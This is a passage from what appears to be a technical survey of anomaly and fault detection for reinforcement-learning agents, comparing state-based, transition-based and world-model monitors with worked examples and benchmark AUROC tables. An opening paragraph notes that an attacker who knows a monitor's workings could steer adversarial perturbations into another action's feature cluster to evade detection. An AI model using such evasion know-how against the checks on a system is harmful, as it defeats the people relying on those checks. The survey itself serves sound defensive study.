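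The adversarial tests show a benefit and a risk of using the agent's own features. An attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, but to change the agent's action, the attack has to move the internal features, and the monitor measures that movement. However, the monitor can miss an attack that moves the features into another action's cluster. In the steering example, moving the feature from −3 to 0 raises the score from 0 to 9, but moving it to +3, the centre of the other action's cluster, brings the score back to 0. An attacker who knows how the monitor works could aim for that point.

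The features also limit what the monitor can detect. If the network has learned to discard part of the observation, a fault there leaves f(s) unchanged, and by the data processing inequality no score computed from f(s) can reveal it. Missing the fault may be harmless while the agent's choices do not depend on that part, but it matters more if the discarded reading is an early sign of a fault that will later affect the agent.

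All three kinds of outlier alter single observations without changing the rules of the game, so the results concern sensory anomalies. The 2024 revision covers both offline and online settings. If the agent is still learning while the monitor runs, its features keep changing, so the means and covariances need repeated refitting.

### Kernel density and autoencoder scores

Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability, usually a Gaussian, on every clean state and averages the bumps. This avoids assuming that clean states form a few Gaussian clusters. The score is the negative logarithm of the average at the new state, so a state with few clean neighbours scores high.

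The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, largely determines how well this works. Suppose half of the clean states lie at −3 and half at +3. With a bandwidth of 1, the estimated density at either cluster is about 45 times the density at 0, so a state at 0 looks abnormal. With a bandwidth of 3, the bumps overlap so much that the density at 0 is about 7% higher than at the clusters. The monitor then ranks a state that never occurs in the clean data as the most normal one. If the bandwidth is too small, every clean state that is not very close to an earlier one looks abnormal.

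No bandwidth works well when there are many readings and limited data. If 15,000 clean states were spread evenly over the range of each reading, a new state with two readings would have about 600 of them within a tenth of each reading's range. With eight readings, as in the lander's state, the expected number is 0.04. Real states fill much less of the space because physics and the policy confine them, so the method can still work on small systems, but it is unlikely to work on raw images.

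An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a state into a shorter code and then rebuilds an approximation of the state from that code. By training on clean states, it learns the patterns that make this compression possible. The score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt states, on the theory that the network will rebuild unfamiliar states badly.

An autoencoder's typical failure is to rebuild some unfamiliar states very well. In the height and speed example, a linear autoencoder that compresses the two features into one number does best by recording the position along the line y = x. It rebuilds the slow craft at (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), an error of 4.5, so it catches that craft. But it rebuilds a craft at (10, 10), ten standard deviations out on both readings, with an error of 0 because the craft follows the learned pattern. The squared Mahalanobis distance of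 that state is about 105. Larger networks can make the same mistake in less obvious ways. For instance, a blank camera image may be easier to rebuild than any clean image because it contains little detail.

### Changed physics and the limits of a state score

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed testing detectors by corrupting the agent's observations in environments with images and changing physical parameters in environments with numerical states. Changes to physical parameters are harder for a state monitor to detect, because they affect its score only through the states the agent goes on to reach. Mittag and colleagues have since compared different kinds of monitors under a common set of faults.

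A simple model shows how much can escape. Let x be the lander's sideways distance from the centre of the pad, in arbitrary units. Under clean conditions the policy corrects a tenth of the error at each step, and random gusts add noise ε with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

x' = 0.9x + ε

The variance v settles where v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v ≈ 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. Now suppose a fault makes the side engines far too strong, so that each correction overshoots to the other side:

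x' = −0.9x + ε

The craft now swings from side to side, but v satisfies the same equation as before. If the noise is Gaussian, x has the same distribution at every step, and a state monitor's AUROC is 0.5. A transition monitor detects the change quickly. From x = 3, it predicts that the craft will move to about 2.7, but the craft moves on average to −2.7, an error of 5.4 standard deviations.

Averaging the Mahalanobis score over many steps does not help detect the fault. Reversing the sign of every second reading turns the faulty process into the clean one, and this does not change the squared distance x²/v. The sequence of scores therefore has the same distribution in both cases, however long the record is.

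The same limit applies whenever a fault puts plausible states in the wrong order. If all of the lander's sensors freeze during a clean flight, the last reading repeats indefinitely, and a state monitor gives it the same normal score each time. A plausible state may also follow the wrong action. If the craft drifts left after a command to move right, each position may still be familiar, and a monitor that reads only states has no record of the command.

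State scores have an advantage when a weak fault keeps pushing in the same direction. Suppose the engines are healthy but a steady wind adds 0.5 to x at each step:

x' = 0.9x + 0.5 + ε

Each transition is off by only half a standard deviation, so a transition monitor that checks one step at a time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, flags only 8% of the windy steps. But the pushes accumulate faster than the policy removes them, until the average position settles at 5, which is 2.2 standard deviations from the clean average. Once it has settled, a state monitor with the same false-alarm rate flags 59% of steps. The craft takes about seven steps to drift halfway there. A transition monitor could nearly match the state monitor by averaging its signed errors over 20 steps.

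A state monitor can also detect problems when the dynamics have not changed. Prashant and colleagues point out that methods designed to detect altered transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause of a problem. When the lander starts at an extreme tilt, a state monitor can raise the alarm before the craft has moved. The score does not depend on what displaced the craft, so the monitor needs no model of the fault but also cannot identify it. A steady wind, a weak side engine and a biased position sensor can all produce a score of 5.

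## Transition monitors: errors in predicting the next state

Engineers usually build a transition monitor by training a model on clean data to predict the next state. The monitor scores the difference between the prediction and what the agent then observes, so it catches the overshooting side engines that left every state score unchanged. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, called this principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure" and built a monitor and a benchmark based on it.

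### Forecasts from past states

One transition monitor is a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). It can describe the whole range of possible next readings, whereas a network trained to minimise squared error predicts only their average. The RIQN takes the past states and a fraction q between 0 and 1, and outputs the value that the next reading should stay below with probability q. When q = 0.9 during training, the loss penalises a reading above the output about nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the network learns to output a value that about 90% of readings fall below. After training, feeding in a random q gives a random sample from the predicted distribution.

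The RIQN is recurrent, meaning that it carries a summary of earlier states from step to step. It therefore draws on history, as trajectory monitors do, but its score still compares one observed state with a forecast. Danesh and Fern trained a separate network for each reading, and none takes the agent's actions as input.

To forecast several steps ahead, the RIQN draws a sample of the next state, treats it as a real observation and repeats the process. Errors compound along the way, so Danesh and Fern trained the networks partly on their own samples. They used an ensemble of five models with eight samples each, and scored each state by its average distance from the 40 forecasts made Δ steps earlier:

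Aₜ = (1/40) × Σᵢ |sₜ − ŝₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|₁

Here ŝₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th forecast, and |·|₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all readings. The experiments used horizons Δ of 1, 10 and 20 steps.

Over a longer prediction horizon, the effect of a weak fault can accumulate. For example, suppose the lander in a steady wind follows x' = 0.9x + 0.5 + ε, but the model includes only the windless dynamics. One step ahead, the wind shifts the craft 0.5 standard deviations from the forecast. Ten steps ahead, the shift is 3.3 units, while the standard deviation of the noise has grown only to 2.2, so the shift is 1.5 standard deviations. At 20 steps, it is 1.9 standard deviations.

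### Four sensor faults and four dynamics faults

The benchmark covers seven simulated environments, including several running robots, a cart that balances a pole, and LunarLander. For each environment, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 clean trajectories and 1,000 with each fault. The fault starts at a random step and lasts until the trajectory ends.

Four of the faults corrupt the sensors by adding random noise, setting readings to zero, multiplying readings by a constant, or adding noise that grows over time. Each affects at most 20% of the readings, and the policy acts on the corrupted values. The other four change the dynamics by adding wind from the left, adding wind from the right, altering gravity, or altering parts of the machine, such as the length of the pole or the power of an engine. Danesh and Fern simulated the wind by changing the agent's actions before they reached the simulator,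 so the wind also resembles an actuator fault.

The faults were deliberately mild so that the agent would not crash soon after onset, since a crash is trivial to detect. The lander's average return fell from 214 to between 81 and 186, depending on the fault.

Dynamics faults were much harder to detect than sensor faults. Danesh and Fern compared four predictors: the RIQN, a variant that averages its samples at each step, a simpler recurrent network and a random forest. With one-step forecasts, the average AUROC of the four predictors ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across environments for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics faults. On LunarLander, the RIQN scored 1.00 on sensor faults and 0.82 on dynamics faults.

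The growing sensor noise was the hardest sensor fault to detect when predicting one step ahead, and longer horizons helped, as the wind example would suggest. But longer horizons made zeroed sensors harder to detect, and the shortest horizon was slightly better for dynamics faults. Memory mattered more than the horizon. When Danesh and Fern replaced it with a fixed window of recent states, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant, a four-legged robot. Using five models instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08.

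Danesh and Fern raised alarms using a rule that accumulates high scores over time. The average delay across predictors was about five to seven steps, but the monitors raised alarms on 9% to 18% of clean steps. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 12% of steps would have an average delay of about seven steps. Danesh and Fern considered the false-alarm rates far too high for practical use and wanted them reduced by orders of magnitude.

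Their AUROC also compares scores from before and after onset in the same trajectory, so it does not control for natural drift in the scores as a matched-time comparison would.

### PEDM: sampling the possible next states

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) made two changes: their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) takes the agent's action as an input and predicts only one step ahead. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on a faster detector, still called PEDM the state of the art.

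Fitting starts with 50 clean episodes from the trained agent, 45 to train the model and five to set a threshold. Five neural networks take the current state and action, and each outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every reading in the next state. The networks start from different random weights, and each learns from its own bootstrap sample, a random draw of transitions with replacement. For one reading s', the training loss is, up to a constant,

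½ ln σ² + (s' − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises errors, but less where the network predicts a large variance. The first term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to predict a larger variance where clean outcomes vary more. The predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences among the five networks capture epistemic uncertainty.

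To score a transition, PEDM draws 200 samples of the next state from each network, 1,000 in all. It then measures how far each sample ŝ lies from the observed next state s', averaging over the n readings:

d(ŝ, s') = (1/n) × Σⱼ (ŝⱼ − s'ⱼ)²

The formal definition does not specify how to combine the 1,000 distances. Haider and colleagues tested several options, including the mean, median, maximum and minimum, and found that the minimum worked best in every scenario. Mittag and colleagues therefore define PEDM's score as the minimum. They sum the squared errors, whereas Haider and colleagues average them. This multiplies every score by n, so the AUROC does not change.

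Suppose the monitor reads only the lander's sideways and vertical velocities, and two networks each give two samples of the next reading. After a command to fire a side engine, the samples are (1.0, −2.0), (1.2, −2.1), (0.9, −1.8) and (1.1, −2.2). If the lander then moves at (1.1, −2.0), the distances are 0.005, 0.010, 0.040 and 0.020, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.005. If the engine barely fires and the lander moves at (0.2, −2.0), the distances are 0.320, 0.505, 0.265 and 0.425, and the score is 0.265, which is 53 times as high.

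Taking the minimum error means that one good prediction is enough to make a transition look normal. This helps when several outcomes are possible, but with too many samples the monitor would miss anomalies, because one sample would eventually land near any observation. For a single reading, if 1,000 samples are drawn from a Gaussian, there is a 59% chance that at least one falls within 0.1 standard deviations of an observation three standard deviations from the mean. With many readings this is much less likely, because one sample has to match all of them at once. Haider and colleagues acknowledged the problem but did not encounter it in their experiments, where the states had between five and 23 dimensions.

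They also tried scoring each transition by its likelihood under the predicted Gaussians. This did about as well on their simplest task but worse on the others, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.93 on HalfCheetah. They attribute this to tiny errors, which can greatly lower the likelihood when there are many readings. For example, if a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 for a nearly constant reading, an error of 0.01 adds 50 nats to the negative log-likelihood, though the squared error is only 0.0001.

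### PEDM's original results

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks: Cartpole, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. To simulate faults, they changed the mass of the body, applied an outside force, multiplied the actions by a constant, or added a constant or random noise to the actions. They ran 100 episodes per fault, and each fault began at a random step. The severe versions changed the original values by up to 100%.

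The table gives the average AUROC for severe faults. The nearest-neighbour monitor uses the distance to the closest clean data as its score, and the LSTM is another recurrent network that predicts the next state.

| Monitor | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbours, states only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
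| LSTM, with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| LSTM, states only | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Single Gaussian over states | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

PEDM's lead is largest on Cartpole, where the policy corrected even severe faults so well that its return fell by only 2%. The pole stayed in familiar positions, so state monitors had little to detect, but each push still had a different effect from the one expected for that action. On HalfCheetah, the nearest-neighbour monitors did about as well as PEDM without a dynamics model.

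PEDM's large lead over the RIQN is harder to interpret. Haider and colleagues collected 50 clean episodes per environment, whereas Danesh and Fern had 10,000 trajectories, so the RIQN may have had too little data. Timing also distorted the results. In Cartpole and Pusher, the agent moves quickly into a stable position and stays there. The short opening phase is rare in the clean data, so many monitors give it high anomaly scores, even though most of it comes before the fault.

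This effect can be strong, as the tests with minor faults show. These faults changed the original values by 1% and hardly affected the return. PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance, while the RIQN scored 0.25 on Pusher. A fault that small can't make the later states look much more normal, so the low score comes mostly from the timing of the scores. Timing probably also lowered the RIQN's score under severe faults, which was 0.42.

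Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on the four sensor faults from Danesh and Fern's benchmark. They described the benchmark as containing only observation noise, but half of its faults change the dynamics. PEDM's average AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the seven environments. It was higher than the RIQN figure they quoted in three environments and lower in four. The quoted figures, 0.91 to 0.95, do not match Danesh and Fern's own table, where the RIQN scores at least 0.98 on sensor faults in six environments. Haider and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the original results, so this comparison does not establish which monitor is better.

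Growing sensor noise was again the hardest fault to detect, with an AUROC of 0.57 on the cart and pole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. It also reduced the return less than the other sensor faults.

Haider and colleagues tested the highest and the average score on clean validation data as alarm thresholds. They compared them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of faulty steps that the monitor catches. The highest score was the better threshold on three tasks, including Cartpole, where its F1 was 0.92. On HalfCheetah, its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the average. The five validation episodes contain 5,000 steps on HalfCheetah but only 1,000 on Cartpole. The maximum of a larger set tends to be higher, so more clean data raised the threshold and made the monitor less sensitive.

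In later comparisons by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM had the highest average AUROC of eight detectors on LunarLander but scored lower than several newer detectors across six environments.

### Prediction error and ensemble disagreement

An ensemble also offers a score that does not use the observed next state. Sedlmeier and colleagues' bootstrap methods measured disagreement about future rewards, and ensemble disagreement applies the same idea to predictions of the next state. With M networks, predictions ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ and their average s̄, it is

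(1/M) × Σₘ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all readings. This score does not test whether the predictions came true.

In the side-engine example, the variance of the four samples, averaged over the two readings, is 0.017. This variance is the same whether the engine works or fails, because the monitor can compute it before the craft moves. When a dynamics fault begins, the state and action are still ordinary, so the first faulty transition cannot raise the disagreement. Disagreement can rise later if the fault leads the agent into unfamiliar states.

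Haider and colleagues tested replacing PEDM's score with the variance of its samples, which combines the disagreement between networks and the spread each network predicts. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.49 on Cartpole, from 0.93 to 0.70 on HalfCheetah, from 0.85 to 0.74 on Pusher and from 0.89 to 0.48 on Reacher. They suspected that the networks often make similar, confident mistakes on anomalous states, which keeps the variance low. On Cartpole, the policy kept the pole in familiar states, which may be enough to explain the drop.

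Disagreement has a practical advantage over prediction error, which is available only after the agent acts. Disagreement needs only the current state and the proposed action, so a monitor could use it to check an action before the agent carries it out.

### Why a large error is ambiguous

Mittag and colleagues point out that a large prediction error can mean either that the transition is anomalous or that it was always hard to predict. For one reading, suppose the clean next value has variance σ² and the model's prediction is off by b on average. If a fault shifts the average next value by δ, the expected squared error changes from

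σ² + b²  to  σ² + (δ − b)²

A large error can come from noise, a poor model or a fault. If δ equals b, the fault makes the predictions more accurate.

Noise is the easiest of these to correct for. Suppose the model predicts the average velocity exactly, and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.1 in calm air and 1 in gusts. An observation 0.5 away from the prediction has a squared error of 0.25 in both cases, but it is five standard deviations away in calm air and half a standard deviation away in gusts. If PEDM's networks have learned both spreads correctly, its 1,000 samples extend about 0.32 from the average in calm air, so the score, which is the minimum squared error, is about 0.03. In gusts, one of the samples almost certainly lies very close to the observation, so the score is practically zero.

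Contacts are harder to predict because the lander's downward velocity drops to zero almost at once when its leg touches the ground. A model that slightly misjudges the height may predict the touchdown one step late and make a large error on a normal landing. Mittag and colleagues note that model errors typically rise late in an episode, particularly near contacts and at the end.

In the ring from the worked example, when the agent is in cell 2 and commands a move right under clean conditions, it reaches cell 3 with probability 0.9 and slips to cell 1 with probability 0.1. Suppose it instead jams and stays in cell 2, which never happens in clean data.

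| Score | Obeys (cell 3) | Slips (cell 1) | Jams (cell 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the average prediction, 2.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.64 |
| Average distance from samples of the two true outcomes | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Minimum squared distance from the same samples | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum squared distance from 1,000 samples of one fitted Gaussian | about 0 | below 0.01 | about 0 |

The first two scores are higher for an ordinary slip than for an impossible jam, so any threshold that catches jams also flags every slip. The minimum separates them perfectly if the samples come from the true outcomes. But each of PEDM's networks predicts a single Gaussian, which must be wide enough to cover both cells 1 and 3. Some of its samples land near cell 2, so PEDM would miss the jam.

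Leaving out the action makes the ambiguity worse. Without the command, cells 1 and 3 are equally likely, and the average prediction is cell 2. The squared error is then 1 for every normal move and 0 for a jam. Averaging the distances from samples of the true outcomes, as the RIQN does, gives 1 for both normal moves and for the jam. Mittag and colleagues explain that a model without the action as an input has to cover the outcomes of every action the policy might take, so an anomalous next state can fall within that range and go undetected.

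### Predictable steps in unfamiliar places

On the renumbered ring, a model that had learned the rule for moves predicted them correctly in cells that training never covered, so a small error doesn't show that the agent is in a familiar situation. If a single gust throws the lander far off course, the monitor may record only one large error. At the next step, the model starts from the new position and predicts the motion correctly, so the score returns to normal while the lander is still off course. A state monitor would keep raising alarms until the lander returned. Disagreement between networks might help, unless they all extrapolate in the same way.

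PEDM judges each error by itself, so it also ignores any pattern among successive errors. Nasvytis and colleagues criticise PEDM because it can therefore miss noise that is correlated over time.

### Which action goes into the model

To detect an actuator fault, a monitor like PEDM needs the action that the policy commanded. If the log records the executed action instead, the transitions look normal.

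In PEDM's original evaluation, three of the five faults scaled, shifted or added noise to the action after the policy had chosen it, and PEDM received the policy's original choice. If it had received the altered action, the transitions would have been normal, and PEDM could have detected these faults only if the altered actions or the resulting states were unfamiliar to its model.

Even a transition monitor that receives the commanded action can detect an actuator fault only when the fault changes what the machine does. If the actuator sticks on "do nothing" and the policy would have chosen "do nothing" 80% of the time anyway, only 20% of steps can produce an unusual error.

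In their stuck-actuator test, Mittag and colleagues log the commands where detectors can read them and store the executed actions separately. They stress that PEDM detects the fault only through the unexpected next state and never compares the commanded and executed actions. On a machine that reports both, an engineer could find this fault by comparing them, without a model of the dynamics.

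## Transition monitors with thresholds derived from theory

Haider and colleagues found that no single rule for setting PEDM's alarm threshold worked best on every task. Two other groups have tried to derive the threshold from theory. Prashant and colleagues use conformal calibration and claim a guaranteed rate of detection. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses an inequality between several predictions of one neural network.

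### From a definition to a test

Prashant and colleagues write their definition, that a transition is OOD if its probability differs between training and deployment, as

Pr( T_train(s' | s, π(s)) ≠ T_deploy(s' | s, π(s)) ) > δ

where T is the transition function, π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, and δ is a tolerance. A monitor never observes T_deploy, so they replace the condition with one about the next state s' that the agent actually reaches:

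Pr( E_train[s'] ≠ s' ) > δ

E_train[s'] is the average next state under the training dynamics. For states without a numerical order, they use the most frequent next state instead.

The second condition no longer matches the definition. On the clean ring, the most frequent outcome of a command is that the agent obeys it, but 10% of the time the agent does something else. With δ = 0.05, the condition therefore labels every clean transition OOD, although nothing has changed. This is partly deliberate, because Prashant and colleagues also want to flag states whose outcomes are inherently unpredictable. With continuous readings, the next state almost never equals the average exactly, so the condition would flag every transition. In practice, their monitor measures how poorly a neural network reconstructs the next state.

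### Rebuilding the next state

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it receives a label, here the current state s, during both compression and rebuilding, and it turns its input, the next state s', into a Gaussian distribution over codes. The standard training loss penalises both rebuilding errors and codes that carry much information, so the network learns to use s where it can. Prashant and colleagues train five CVAEs with different random starting weights on the agent's transitions. Each CVAE's score is the mean squared error between the observed and rebuilt next states.

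They expect this reconstruction error to be large for any rarely seen transition, whether the state or the dynamics is unfamiliar. But a CVAE receives s' as input, whereas PEDM has to predict it, so a CVAE can copy a fault into its reconstruction and leave little error. Suppose a linear CVAE's code records one direction of variation, which has variance 1 in clean data, and reproduces 90% of any deviation along it. A fault of three standard deviations in that direction leaves an error of 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. This is less than the 0.1 that ordinary noise contributes on average in a direction the code ignores, if that direction's clean variance is 0.1.

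The CVAEs also do not take the action as an input, which loses no information if the policy always picks the same action in the same state. But Prashant and colleagues trained their agents with Advantage Actor-Critic, whose policies usually sample actions at random. If the deployed agent samples too, leaving out the action makes faults harder to detect, as it did on the ring.

### What the conformal step bounds

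To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues run the agent for M steps in the training environment, collect the errors of all N networks and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position δ × M × N. With 200 steps, five networks and δ = 0.05, it is the 50th smallest of 1,000 errors. The monitor raises an alarm when all five new errors are at or above the threshold.

They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, here 95%. But the calibration set contains only errors from clean transitions, so it can only fix the false-positive rate. A single network's error on a new clean transition is at or above the 50th smallest calibration error about 95% of the time, so a monitor with one network would flag about 95% of clean transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of faulty ones, provided that faults never make small errors more common. Raising an alarm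 at random on 95% of steps would do as well.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce it. If the five errors were independent, all five would reach the threshold on 77% of clean transitions (0.95⁵). However, a fault that barely changed the errors would also raise an alarm only 77% of the time, below the guaranteed 95%. Restoring the guarantee regardless of how the five errors are related would require δ = 0.01 for each network, which would increase false alarms again.

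The proviso about small errors can also fail. Suppose the agent trained in gusty air and is deployed in calm air, and the error comes entirely from the gusts. The calm transitions are OOD by definition because the transition probabilities have changed, but they are easier to reconstruct. If the errors are Gaussian before squaring and their standard deviation falls to a tenth of its training value, a single network flags only 53% of transitions at δ = 0.05.

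Prashant and colleagues set their detection threshold at the 5th percentile of clean reconstruction errors. Their introduction to conformal prediction uses a score that is high for normal data, so rejecting the lowest 5% is correct there. Reconstruction error is low for normal data, so the ordinary conformal threshold would be the 95th percentile. That threshold would limit a single network's false alarms to about 5%, but it would not guarantee detection.

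### Calibration on dependent steps

The limit on false alarms rests on assumptions too. Bates, Candès and colleagues stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that, even with independent data, the limit holds only on average over calibration sets, and an engineer has just one. With 99 independent clean scores and the threshold at the 95th smallest, the average false-alarm rate is 5%, but about one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 8%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter thresholds that, with high probability, keep the rate within the limit for the engineer's own calibration set, though these thresholds sometimes miss more outliers.

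They also show that pooling conformal scores can cause too many false alarms. Every new score is compared with the same calibration set, so the resulting p-values are correlated. In large samples with three new points for every calibration point, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Prashant and colleagues also calibrate on successive steps of a rollout, which are not independent. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, work out how much this can matter. Their bound depends on the mixing time t_mix, roughly the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. With n calibration steps, the false-alarm rate can miss its target by an amount of order

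√(t_mix × ln n / n)

Transitions on the clean ring have a mixing time of six steps. Zheng and Proutiere's explicit bound then allows a miss of up to 33 percentage points with 1,000 calibration steps and 4.3 points with 100,000. If the mixing time were 500 steps, about the length of one long lander flight, the bound with 10,000 calibration steps would be 80 points, which is too loose to be useful.

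These are worst cases, and the actual miss can be much smaller because it depends on how dependent the scores are. Successive positions on the ring are strongly dependent, but slips are independent, so a score that depends only on whether the agent slipped satisfies the conformal assumption exactly. A good transition model could bring a real agent's scores close to independence. But model errors rise near contacts, as Mittag and colleagues describe, and this is likely to leave some dependence.

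Zheng and Proutiere propose keeping only one calibration step in every K, which reduces the coverage gap to order t_mix / (n ln n). Keeping one step in 500 from a record of 10,000 leaves 20 scores, which cannot support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 21. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead calibrates on whole trajectories, which limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful trajectory to δ, as long as the trajectories are independent and their distribution has not shifted.

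A 5% limit is also an average over situations. If touchdowns make up 5% of clean steps, a monitor that raises an alarm at every touchdown and at no other clean step still meets the limit. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) notes that turning an average guarantee into a conditional one is not straightforward when the data are dependent.

The states an agent visits may also change. Suppose operators start releasing the lander from a new side of the pad. The dynamics are the same, but the CVAEs were trained on few such states, so their errors rise and the 5% limit no longer applies. A fault that pushes the agent into unfamiliar states has the same effect, and alarms may then continue after the dynamics return to normal.

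### How the CVAE monitor performed

Prashant and colleagues tested their monitor, COTD, on LunarLander, the four-legged Ant, CartPole and Pendulum. For each, they ran 1,000 episodes in the unchanged environment, 500 with randomly perturbed actions and 500 with altered physical parameters. Some alterations were extreme, with CartPole's gravity, normally 10, taking any value from 0.1 to 50.

They compared COTD with PEDM, DEXTER (a trajectory monitor by Nasvytis and colleagues), and two monitors based on the agent's uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC of the three monitors designed to detect changed dynamics.

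| Environment | Change | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Parameters | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LunarLander | Actions | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Ant | Parameters | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Ant | Actions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum | Parameters | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Pendulum | Actions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| CartPole | Parameters | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CartPole | Actions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

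COTD has the highest average AUROC over the two kinds of change in all four environments, but DEXTER does better on perturbed actions in three of them. PEDM's average on CartPole was 0.69, far below the 0.96 that Haider and colleagues reported for severe faults on their version of the task. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the faults, agents and scoring all differed, but they show how heavily an AUROC depends on the test used.

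In a separate test, the environments were unchanged and the OOD states were rarely visited and unpredictable ones, such as a pendulum swinging unusually fast. COTD scored between 0.77 and 0.94, while the better of the two uncertainty monitors scored between 0.76 and 0.88 but beat COTD on Pendulum.

None of these figures tests the guarantee, because AUROC does not measure whether a chosen δ achieved the guaranteed detection rate. Prashant and colleagues chose five networks because that number gave a good false-positive rate. They also report that training the CVAEs on states two steps apart made detection more accurate but slower.

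### A bound computed by a world model

Zollicoffer and colleagues look for novelties, meaning sudden and permanent changes in how the environment looks or behaves, in settings where the agent sees only images. Their agent uses DreamerV2, which learns a world model (a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions) and trains its policy on the model's predictions. At each step, the model summarises the past states and actions in a list of numbers h and compresses the current image x into a code z.

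The model predicts z from the history alone, p(z | h), and again from the history and the image, p(z | h, x). The model's surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. Training reduces surprise, so after training it should be high mainly for things the model has not learned. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) reports that surprise grows in proportion to the noise injected into the sensors.

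Turning surprise into alarms normally requires a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing one takes some idea of how large the anomalies will be, which nobody has for a truly unforeseen change. Instead, they compute a limit afresh at every step by running the model with a blank history h₀. This gives a prediction from the image alone, p(z | h₀, x), and one from neither source, p(z | h₀). Let D(·) be the divergence of the full prediction p(z | h, x) from each of the others. The monitor raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

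D(history) ≤ D(neither) − D(image)

Suppose z records only whether a door is open, and the agent has just used its key. Normally the door opens, and the model gives "open" a probability of 0.99 from the history and image together, 0.95 from the history alone, 0.90 from the image alone and 0.50 from neither. The surprise is 0.02 nats, below the limit of 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the door jams, the image shows it closed, and the probability of "open" falls to 0.01 from both together and 0.10 from the image alone, but the history alone still gives 0.95. The surprise rises to 2.91 nats while the limit stays at 0.57, so the monitor raises an alarm.

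The limit is lenient. In this example, the alarm sounds only when the probability of the true outcome given the history falls below about 0.54, at which point the history is hardly more useful than no information. A fault that makes the history only slightly misleading at each step will not trigger the alarm.

Zollicoffer and colleagues justify the inequality by assuming that training has reduced the surprise to zero and that the model matches the true distribution. Even with these assumptions, the inequality requires that the image, on average, make the code more probable than it was under the blank prediction. They describe the result as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee, and note that the inequality can fail without any novelty. They do not prove a limit on false alarms or missed changes.

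They call the method free of additional hyperparameters. This is true of the alarm rule, but the divergences depend on how the model was trained, including how much weight the training loss gives to surprise. Early in training, the monitor flags every new observation. The objection to thresholds is also too broad, since an engineer can choose one from clean data and an acceptable false-alarm rate without knowing anything about the anomalies. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a plain threshold on the prediction errors of DreamerV3, the successor model, because those errors stay nearly flat once the model is trained.

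### Results on images

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound on a simple grid world, four Atari games and four simulated robots seen through a camera. They compared it with Danesh and Fern's RIQN and with PP-MARE, a monitor of their own that compares the images the world model rebuilds before and after it receives the real one. Both RIQN and PP-MARE needed tuned thresholds.

The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots. The table shows the average delay in steps and the AUROC for six of the changes.

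| Change | Bound: delay | Surprise: AUROC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Humanoid: heavy noise | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.71 | 347.5 | 0.51 |
| SeaQuest: gravity gradually rises | 45.8 | 0.95 | 157.3 | 0.39 |
| Cartpole: heavier pole (milder version) | 51.9 | 0.80 | 6.2 | 0.92 |
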